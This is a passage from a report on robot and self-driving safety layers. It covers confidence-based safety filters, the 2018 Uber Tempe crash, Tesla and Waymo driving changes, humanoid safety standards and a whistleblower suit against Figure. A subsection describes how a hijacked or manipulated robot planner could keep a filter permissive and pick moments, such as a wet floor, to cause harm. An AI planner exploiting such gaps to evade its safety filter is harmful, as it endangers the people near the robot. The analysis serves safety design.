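| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With normal grip, none of the filtered cars crashed, as the theory predicts. On the slippery track, cars with the permissive filter crashed in 10 laps and timed out in 2. Cars with the confidence-based filter completed all 60 laps and were half a second faster than those with the strict one. In this test, the confidence-based filter matched the permissive filter's speed and the strict filter's safety record.

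On a track with normal grip, replacing the strict filter with the permissive one saved 1 second per lap, or about 3%. The unfiltered car was almost 8 seconds faster than the strict one, though it finished only 15 laps, which may have been on the easiest track. Relaxing γ recovered perhaps an eighth of the time lost to the filter, but the car crashed in a sixth of laps once the track was slippery. A strict fixed filter looks like a reasonable choice on these numbers, even without a confidence score. A robot with a less predictable job might gain more from modulation, but nobody has yet shown this on a general-purpose robot.

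Borquez and Fisac state two conditions for the scheme to work. The policy must be more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low, and outside the operational design domain, confidence must be low where the filter's model is wrong. In their simulation, the second condition held partly by luck, because the confidence network can't detect friction. It gave the sharp corners low scores because their shape was unfamiliar, and sharp corners are also where a lack of grip is most dangerous. If a gentle corner like those in the training data had been icy, nothing would have caused the network to lower its score.

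### When the planner is confident and wrong, or subverted

Inside the operational design domain, a wrong confidence score does little harm because the safety proof holds at every value of γ the filter can use. At worst, a falsely high score makes the robot run with γ = 0.55. A planner that is mistaken or controlled by an attacker still can't drive the robot into a forbidden state.

That protection covers only the states the designers forbade. *Physical AI* lists, among the remaining threats, malicious goals that satisfy every enforced constraint. A robot that pours cleaning fluid into a saucepan may never come near the edge of its safe set, whatever the value of γ.

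Outside the domain, the scheme works only as well as the confidence score, and current robot models' scores are unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found that the models' confidence did not match how often they succeeded. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether a widely used model was less confident in runs that went on to fail. A randomly chosen failed run had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen successful one 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

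After Godwin retrained the model on its own successes and failures, the score improved to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. About a quarter of such pairs would still be in the wrong order, so a filter that used this score to set γ would sometimes relax just before a failure. Godwin tested only one model on simulated tasks and did not connect the score to a filter.

The score Borquez and Fisac use is harder to fool than a model's own confidence because a separate network calculates it from the sensor readings, so a planner can't influence it just by reporting that it is certain. But the network measures how familiar the scene is, which has little to do with the planner's goal. If someone manipulates a kitchen robot's planner through a written instruction, the kitchen still looks familiar, so confidence stays high and the filter stays permissive.

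A subverted planner could also choose when to act. In a room the robot knows well, it could steer the robot onto a wet floor or have it pick up a load heavier than the filter's model assumes. The filter's calculations would then be wrong while its margin was small. Borquez and Fisac's conditions describe a policy that fails because it is in an unfamiliar situation, but a hostile planner would look for situations in which those conditions don't hold.

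An alternative is to ignore the planner and adjust the filter according to its own prediction errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares the filter's predictions with what happens and changes the threshold for intervening accordingly. A slippery floor would cause a series of wrong predictions, even if the room looked familiar. But the filter can respond only after errors occur, so the robot may skid before the threshold changes.

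Whether the confidence-based scheme counts as loosening depends on the filter it replaces. Its γ never exceeds 0.55, so it is always at least as strict as the permissive fixed filter, and switching from that filter adds protection. Switching from the strict filter reduces protection, because a planner that keeps the confidence score high then gets γ = 0.55 instead of 0.08. A manufacturer can measure the difference by fixing the score at its maximum and repeating the tests outside the operational design domain. For the racing cars, this is equivalent to using the permissive filter, with which they crashed 10 times in 60 laps.

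## Have developers of self-driving vehicles loosened their own safety layers?

Self-driving cars are the nearest precedent for general-purpose robots, because they run learned software above a braking layer on streets they share with people. Uber weakened that layer in its test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have since let their cars drive faster or more assertively, though neither is known to have weakened emergency braking to do so.

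### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed her. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

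Volvo had built the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber first said, Fortune (2018) reported, that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Volvo and Uber later gave the NTSB two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's if both sent one.

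Uber's own software could also brake, but its developers had restricted when it could brake hard. They defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take deceleration above 7 m/s² or *jerk* (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. After the pause, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those limits; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber called the pause "action suppression" and said it was there to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

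This meant that the car would brake hard for a collision it could prevent, but not to soften one it couldn't.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | Drove on |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
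| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | The operator took the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it classified the situation as an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. The designers also hadn't included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

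Removing the one-second pause alone would not have prevented the collision. From the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. If it had started braking then but kept to Uber's jerk limit, the braking force would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* arrived at a similar 24 mph.

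Volvo's emergency braking system would probably have done much better than Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided it or slowed down substantially. In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference came from what each system was allowed to do next.

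The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators contributed. Uber had relied on the operator to make up for the restricted braking. But in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road, and its supervisors rarely checked the video of operators at work. Rasmussen described this pattern, in which people weaken one layer of protection while relying on another that someone else is weakening.

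Nobody outside the company had to approve any of this, since Arizona didn't require developers to apply for permission to test. Eight days after the crash, the governor suspended Uber's testing in the state.

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. Within nine months of the crash, it had removed the two technical obstacles to leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. It had also shortened the one-second pause in stages and then removed it, quadrupled the jerk limit, and allowed hard braking to soften a crash. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera that chimed when the driver looked away.

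### The argument from false alarms

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there gives the driver behind little time to react. However, the NTSB doesn't report how many of the 25 cars had braked for a false alarm, and drivers also run into cars that are slower or more hesitant than they expect.

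An unnecessary stop on a freeway can be deadly. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. These crashes don't establish that a false alarm stopped the cars, but they show why a developer can't treat stopping as safe everywhere.

An invented example shows how a developer can come under pressure to loosen a safety layer. Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, and one in 500 of these stops causes a rear-end collision. The fleet then has one such collision every 500,000 miles. If hard braking saves a life once every 50 million miles, there are 100 collisions for each life saved. Most of those collisions will be minor, so the braking may well be worth it. But the collisions lead to repair bills and complaints, while a stop that saves a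 life looks like any other hard stop in the data.

A developer can reduce the 100 collisions by delaying the brakes or by identifying objects in the road more accurately. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during a one-second delay, even when the hazard is real. Better recognition does not add this distance. Uber reported that false alarms did not cause more hard braking after it removed the delay, which suggests that it no longer needed one. But its cars were then driving at 25 mph on a single loop, where they had more time to identify each object, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

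### Tesla's speed profiles

In October 2025 Tesla added a setting called Mad Max to its supervised FSD system. According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the setting brings "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", an existing profile. Elon Musk had originally described the mode as a way to get through dense stop-and-go traffic. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of Teslas using FSD exceeding the speed limit by 15 mph or more and failing to stop at stop signs.

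NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation into traffic violations by FSD on 7 October, more than a week before owners received Mad Max. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). None of these can be blamed on the new profile, because they predate it. But Tesla released a more aggressive option while the regulator was already investigating whether the existing ones obeyed the law.

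Tesla apparently needed no one's approval to release the profile. NHTSA asked the company for more information and said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. That position leaves the driver to choose whether to obey the speed limit, while the software's menu offers a faster option.

The investigation has moved slowly. NHTSA gave Tesla an extension in January 2026, after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand for possible traffic violations. Electrek reports that NHTSA is separately examining Tesla's crash reporting, which much of the agency's other work depends on.

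Tesla's driverless taxis have no human driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and rests on three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, the cause could be that the software misses the signs rather than that Tesla allows it to speed.

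### Waymo's assertive cars

Waymo's cars used to be known for their caution, but *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them driving less cautiously in San Francisco. Residents saw the cars change lanes in a tunnel and pull away as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the bonnet. One regular passenger said they now pass closer to other cars than a human driver would. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not fine it, because Californian law provided no way to cite a driverless car.

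Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" and said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco. Cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, he argued, and traffic rules can conflict. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck either blocks the road or crosses a double yellow line, and Waymo's cars now cross the line, as most people would.

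This argument is stronger than it may seem. Before the change, one passenger waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. When a car blocks a lane, other drivers may swerve around it, so some of the caution probably only moved the risk onto other people.

Waymo's safety record also supports its case. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, and its cars have driven 100 million driverless miles. If the figure is roughly right, a Waymo that occasionally bends a rule may still be much safer than the person it replaces. But the record is weak evidence about the change itself. According to NHTSA, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so most of those miles came before the driving that people noticed that autumn. Serious crashes are also so rare that an increase could take a long time to show up, even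 in a fleet that drives about two million miles a week.

Problems came to light sooner with school buses, where violations are easy to see. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes after the school year began, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after updating the software on all of them by 17 November.

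*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from 20 August 2025 until a corrected release on 5 November. Waymo blamed a software flaw. Any link with its assertive driving is a guess, though the recall period overlaps with the months in which people noticed that driving, and going round a stopped truck is similar to going round a stopped bus.

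The recall filing reported no collisions. By the rule of thumb used for the Challenger flights, 19 passes without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about one in six per pass. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools, and CBT News reports that the company refused.

The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The NTSB is investigating passes in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the repair date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

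### Cases of tightening

Developers also make their systems stricter, sometimes at a cost to the business. In spring 2026 Waymo found that its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no permanent fix, so it restricted operation in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and flooding. A day later it took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami until they could handle construction zones better. SFist (2026) pointed out that this ruled out freeway rides to San Francisco's airport on a holiday weekend.

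These measures narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars brake. A robotaxi company can narrow the domain fairly easily because it owns the fleet and can stop taking bookings for a route.

Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The freeway restriction didn't last, and by November Waymo's cars were on Californian freeways again. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred them, saying that three had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department called the robotaxis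 an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Days later Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where people direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, although another report gave 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on the remedy.

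These failures look more like limits in what the software could recognise than the result of a loosened setting. Waymo twice made its system stricter on its own, but in California it took a regulator with the power to keep its cars off the road.

### What this predicts for robots

Of these cases, only Uber's clearly involves a developer weakening an emergency safeguard. Tesla and Waymo relaxed how their cars normally drive, and neither has published the clearances or braking thresholds that would show whether their emergency safeguards also changed. The cases are also a biased sample, because a relaxation that caused no trouble would rarely lead to an investigation or a news story.

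Even so, the motives would carry over to robots. A household robot that freezes whenever a curtain moves has Uber's false-alarm problem, and one that keeps waiting in a doorway for people to pass has Waymo's problem. In either case, the maker could loosen the safety layer with an overnight update. The safety case for that change might be sound for ordinary days, as it partly was for Waymo, without covering a misbehaving planner. Of these cases, the Tempe crash comes closest to testing that situation, because the driving software badly misjudged what lay ahead and the restricted braking layer did almost nothing to correct the error.

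Road vehicles also have institutions that can catch a developer's mistake. When a Waymo struck a child near a primary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the crash report required by federal order five days later. California publishes how far test cars drive each year and when safety drivers take over, and according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it tightened its rules in April. Few robots have anything comparable. In the United States the position is roughly this:

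| | Who must report harm | Who can order a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Automated road vehicles | Manufacturers and operators, for certain crashes | NHTSA |
| Surgical robots | Manufacturers and hospitals, for deaths and serious injuries | The Food and Drug Administration |
| Household robots | Companies, once they learn of a defect that could be a substantial hazard | The Consumer Product Safety Commission |
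| Factory and warehouse robots | Employers, for deaths and severe injuries | No workplace regulator |

Surgical robots are regulated most like cars. Household robots can be recalled, but the company has to judge for itself whether an injury points to a defect, and it may well blame the owner. OSHA can fine an employer over a factory robot, but it can't make the manufacturer reverse an update. Neither these rules nor those for cars require a company to report that it has loosened a filter.

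The public also detects many of the violations on the road. Police officers, passengers and school officials could spot Waymo's because traffic law gives everyone the same visible standards, such as a stop arm or a double yellow line. A kitchen robot has few witnesses and no such markings. If an update let it pass 20 centimetres from a child's head instead of 40, the parents would have to notice the difference by eye.

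## Will humanoid robots ship with strict or permissive safety settings?

Makers of humanoid robots can largely choose the initial safety settings, because the international safety standard for walking robots is still a draft. So far the choice seems to depend on the customer. Factory humanoids will probably ship with strict settings and research humanoids already ship with permissive ones, while home robots could go either way. Unlike with fixed arms, switching off any of these robots can hurt someone.

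### Why the emergency stop is a hazard

When somebody presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stand, so if it loses power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 65 kilograms. If it lost power while leaning 5 degrees and fell like a rigid pole, it would hit the floor about 1.3 seconds later, with its top moving at about 7 metres per second. In reality its knees would buckle and it would drop partly straight down, but a person standing next to it would still have only about a second to move.

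Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety device that created a new danger. The company had added a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot could fall when communication between the two failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and introduced a *category 1 stop*. During this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the safety computer's rating as performance level d, the second-highest of five grades.

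A controlled stop works only while the robot can still balance. A fixed arm's brakes engage even when the power fails, but a humanoid with a broken joint sensor or a crashed balance program may fall even if someone presses a stop button.

Another option is to lower the robot before a person arrives. Agility unveiled its latest model, Digit 5, in September 2026. The robot looks for people and then moves out of the way, stops or sits. The company's technology chief said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

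Sitting is safer than standing because the robot has less far to fall, but sitting down takes time. If a robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.5 metres before it is seated. The robot therefore has to start responding when the person is at least 3.5 metres away, before any allowance for its own movement or for sensor errors. The robot in the earlier walking example, which only had to brake, needed 1.9 metres with those allowances included.

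If 40 people an hour walk past and the robot spends 15 seconds sitting down and getting up for each one, it loses 10 minutes of every hour. If it only has to stand still for 3 seconds each time, it loses 2 minutes. Customers will therefore probably want to loosen the rule for when to sit more than any other setting.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes a compromise in which the robot recognises a person and powers off parts of itself. Cutting power to the arms would keep the robot from hitting the person but not from falling over.

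Other makers design the robot's body to reduce the harm from a fall. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, built its home robot NEO with a soft covering and a weight of about 30 kilograms. The energy of a fall is proportional to weight times height, so NEO would release less than half as much as Digit. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, covers its Gene.01 humanoid with a skin that senses force and proximity, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). A software update cannot remove the protection that low weight and padding provide.

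Wheels avoid much of the problem if the base is wide and heavy enough to stand without power. iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks expects practical humanoids to use wheels, according to Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. A Digit humanoid once fell near him, and he has been reluctant to stand close to walking robots since.

### What the standards cover in December 2026

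The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 caps reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second but sets no default contact limit, leaving each integrator to choose one. The American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the ISO text. Both are written for robots that don't walk. According to ISO's original proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, does not cover industrial workplaces.

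The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft addresses intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If that misuse includes a customer raising the walking speed, manufacturers would have to plan for customers loosening safety settings.

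| Standard | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 and ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Published in 2025 | Walking and falling; homes and public places |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | Homes; robots that an operator drives entirely; installation, which Part 2 will cover |
| ISO 13482 | In force | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25874, common rules for industrial and service robots | Working draft in January 2026 | – |
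| China's six humanoid standards | In force from April 2027 | – |

Drafting of ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is due around the middle of 2028. Humanoid robots will probably be in use before then. Koetsier reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027 (*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026) and expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026 (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026). A guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. European makers and importers will therefore have to show that they meet the new EU Machinery Regulation, which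 applies from January 2027, without a finished standard for walking robots.

China has moved faster and has suggested a speed limit. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, gives 0.5 metres per second as the suggested top speed for a humanoid near people, about half the pace of a strolling adult. Under the same set of standards, a humanoid should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground without a load. A robot that meets both figures can therefore move at least twice as fast as it should near people, so its software has to enforce the lower limit, which works only if the robot detects the person.

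The drafter works at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, whose robot Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds. Its average speed of 11.6 metres per second was 23 times the suggested speed, which gives a robot more than 500 times the kinetic energy. He said the centre's next priority was reliable work rather than pushing limits.

### What the makers have announced

| Robot | Buyers or users | Protection for people nearby | Human control |
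|---|---|---|---|
| Agility, Digit 4 | Factories and warehouses | Physical barriers | Customer's staff, with a control pendant |
| Agility, Digit 5 | The same, from 2027 | No barrier; the robot moves away, stops or sits | A supervisor, with a stop pendant |
| Boston Dynamics, Atlas | Hyundai, its parent company, and research partners | Detection of people, intended to replace a fence | Remote operator or tablet |
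| Tesla, Optimus | Mainly Tesla itself | – | Remote operators helped at a 2024 public event |
| Figure, 02 and 03 | BMW; homes planned | Ran only in off-hours at BMW until March 2025 | – |
| 1X, NEO | Homes | Low weight and soft covering | 1X staff, remotely, with the owner's consent |
| Unitree, G1 | Laboratories and developers | Instruction to keep a safe distance | Developers, down to individual motors |

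Makers publish a robot's maximum load and walking speed far more readily than its limits near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 carries 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from 35, and charges its battery in nine minutes. It omits the distance at which the robot reacts to a person and whether customers can change it. A buyer needs both details to tell whether the default is strict.

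Unitree, a Chinese company, is the clearest exception in who it lets change its robots' controls. The developer version of its G1 humanoid lets a programmer switch off the built-in motion control, along with any safety limits in it, and send commands directly to each joint. In 2025 security researchers also found a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree models, including the G1, that let a nearby attacker take control of the robot.

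### Factories

Factory customers have so far required, or at least accepted, that humanoids work apart from people. Every humanoid that Agility had deployed before Digit 5 worked behind physical barriers, and the company acknowledges that its other safety functions could not guarantee people's safety without them. In 2025 Agility's Melonie Wise told Tech Briefs that "there are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots," meaning robots that can safely share a space with people.

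The barriers are also what Agility most wants to remove. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg (republished in Claims Journal) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs plexiglass walls. Agility argues that safety helps it sell robots, because each improvement lets it enter a market it couldn't serve before. It has about $300 million in multiyear orders, which it could lose if a Digit injured somebody.

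Liability also favours strict defaults. Injured workers in the US usually can't sue their employer, whose insurance compensates them, but they can sue the company that made the robot. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software from 9 December 2026, and makers can be liable for defects that their own updates introduce. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more for humanoids that work outside a barrier, although they have very few accidents to base a price on.

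Liability could also weaken protection, because a maker's safest legal option may be to ship a robot with a strict limit and a menu for changing it. If the robot ships with a limit of 0.5 metres per second near people and the customer raises it to 1, the maker can show who made the change. A strict default would still protect customers who never change it, but those whose robots keep sitting down probably will.

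A serious accident could harm every maker. After the Uber crash in Tempe, Toyota paused its own self-driving tests on public roads, though it had no part in the accident. But a maker that loosens its settings keeps all the extra sales and bears only part of the damage to the industry, so the risk of shared harm is a weaker reason to keep settings strict unless the rules bind everyone. The need for common rules may be one reason Agility proposed the ISO standard and is helping to write it. A strict standard would hold back careless competitors and favour a company that has already paid for the safety work.

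Agility's record doesn't yet show that Digit 5 is safe near people. Its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, but barriers kept people away from them. Those hours are good evidence about the robots' reliability but very little evidence about how they would respond to a worker walking round a corner. The new detection system runs on a computer from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA also operates an accredited laboratory that inspects robotic AI systems, so it could inspect products built on its own safety hardware. Accreditation requires impartiality, but a customer might reasonably want another laboratory's opinion too.

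Strict initial settings are still most likely in factories, where customers have safety staff, employers are legally responsible for the workplace, and a robot that proves too slow can go back behind a barrier. Pressure to loosen the settings will build after delivery. Agility, which had revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, badly needs its robots to be productive. In Fraunhofer IPA's survey, over half of the respondents with risk-assessment experience already found the safety technology for fenceless robots inadequate.

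### Laboratories and shows

A researcher who studies balance needs to command each motor directly. A filter that blocked every unusual motion would block the experiment, so a permissive research robot is reasonable for a laboratory where trained people stand back. But the same model can end up at a trade fair or in a school.

Demonstrations reward speed and risk-taking. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that was training for a competition when it hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Nobody would set a cautious speed limit on a robot built to race. Agility, which competes with the companies that stage demonstrations, argues that when a demonstration robot bumps into or strikes a bystander, its maker has clearly not prioritised safety. Despite Agility's commercial interest, such a collision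 does show that the robot's safety filter, if it had one, was too weak for the setting.

Demonstrations can also make a robot look more widely used than it is. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" of robots at work for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until some time in March, a Figure robot at the company's South Carolina plant had operated only in off-hours, practising picking up and placing parts. This was cautious, since few people would have been around, but it would not have made an impressive video.

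Price competition probably pushes the same way, though not always. Makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research projection cited by Robotics & Automation News, and China has 95% of the market, according to the headline of a Koetsier article. A maker competing on price has an incentive to leave out redundant sensors and a separate safety computer, which buyers can't see in a video. But a slow, light robot may be less dangerous than an expensive one with a good filter, and a $3,555 humanoid is described as "slow, basic, cheap" in another Koetsier headline.

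### Homes and the Figure lawsuit

The strongest allegation that a robot maker loosened its safety plans comes from Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, which wants to sell home robots. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him for his warnings.

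Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) summarises the complaint. It alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. Gruendel also says that staff stood close to robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops, and that Figure abandoned certification of an emergency stop. The company allegedly dropped another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

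According to Newsio, which carries CNBC's report, Gruendel presented a safety plan to two prospective investors who then put money into the company. He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the month the funding round closed, at a valuation of $39 billion. If that is true, Figure kept the plan strict while it helped raise money and loosened it when following it would have cost money.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" which it would discredit in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction", and that he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier. The mismatch between the two explanations helps his retaliation case but doesn't prove his safety claims. In June 2025 he had praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a LinkedIn post about its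 battery, though an employee is unlikely to criticise the company there.

The complaint is one side's account, and it describes tests of a prototype, not a product on sale to households. Figure designed its next model, Figure 03, with foam padding and soft textiles, so it did take some account of contact with people. The case does show how little an outsider could have learned, because a feature removed before the first sale is as hard to detect as a weak factory default.

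Some household chores need more force than a strict limit would allow. To lift 23 kilograms, as Digit 5 can, a robot's arms must push up with about 220 newtons. ISO's technical specification for cobots limits sustained force on a person's chest to 140 newtons. Makers therefore can't rely on weak motors for safety if the robot is to carry heavy shopping. The robot has to recognise whether it is holding a crate or pressing on a person, and use a different force limit for each.

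1X has been stricter in some ways. It made NEO light and soft, and its staff can guide the robot remotely through chores it hasn't learned, at times the owner has agreed to. An operator may notice a toddler that the software misses, but can also make mistakes, and sees the room only through cameras with some delay. The robot therefore needs a safety filter that checks the operator's commands as strictly as the AI's. ISO 25785-1 won't require one, since it excludes homes and robots that an operator drives entirely. ISO 13482 covers home robots, but it leaves the limits largely to the maker's own risk assessment.

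Homes also lack the people who make factories cautious, such as safety officers and the integrators who measure contact force. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who lists children, pets, clutter and changing light among the hazards of a home. Cass sells data services to robot makers, but his list is hard to dispute. Diez, of Agility, thinks robots will reach homes by way of industry, where the company can collect evidence first.

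The facts about 1X suggest that home robots will ship with strict defaults, while Gruendel's allegations suggest permissive ones, but this is too little evidence to predict the market. The first home robots may well have strict settings, because there will be few of them and their makers will watch them closely. Later models will compete on how many chores they finish. Unless a rule prevents it, makers can then loosen the limits on robots already in homes, as Tesla did with its attention monitoring.

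## Which safeguards protect people without slowing the work?

A robot can work faster without looser limits if its safeguard measures more precisely where people are and how quickly the robot can stop. The safeguard then interrupts the work less often, without relying on people moving any slower. In tests on robot arms between 2024 and 2026, the gains from these safeguards ranged from 9% more output to a 60% shorter task. The largest gains were measured in laboratories, and better sensors can also fail in new ways.

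### How far away must a robot stay?

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from people that it can stop before they meet. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the required distance S, in the version used by Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, comes to

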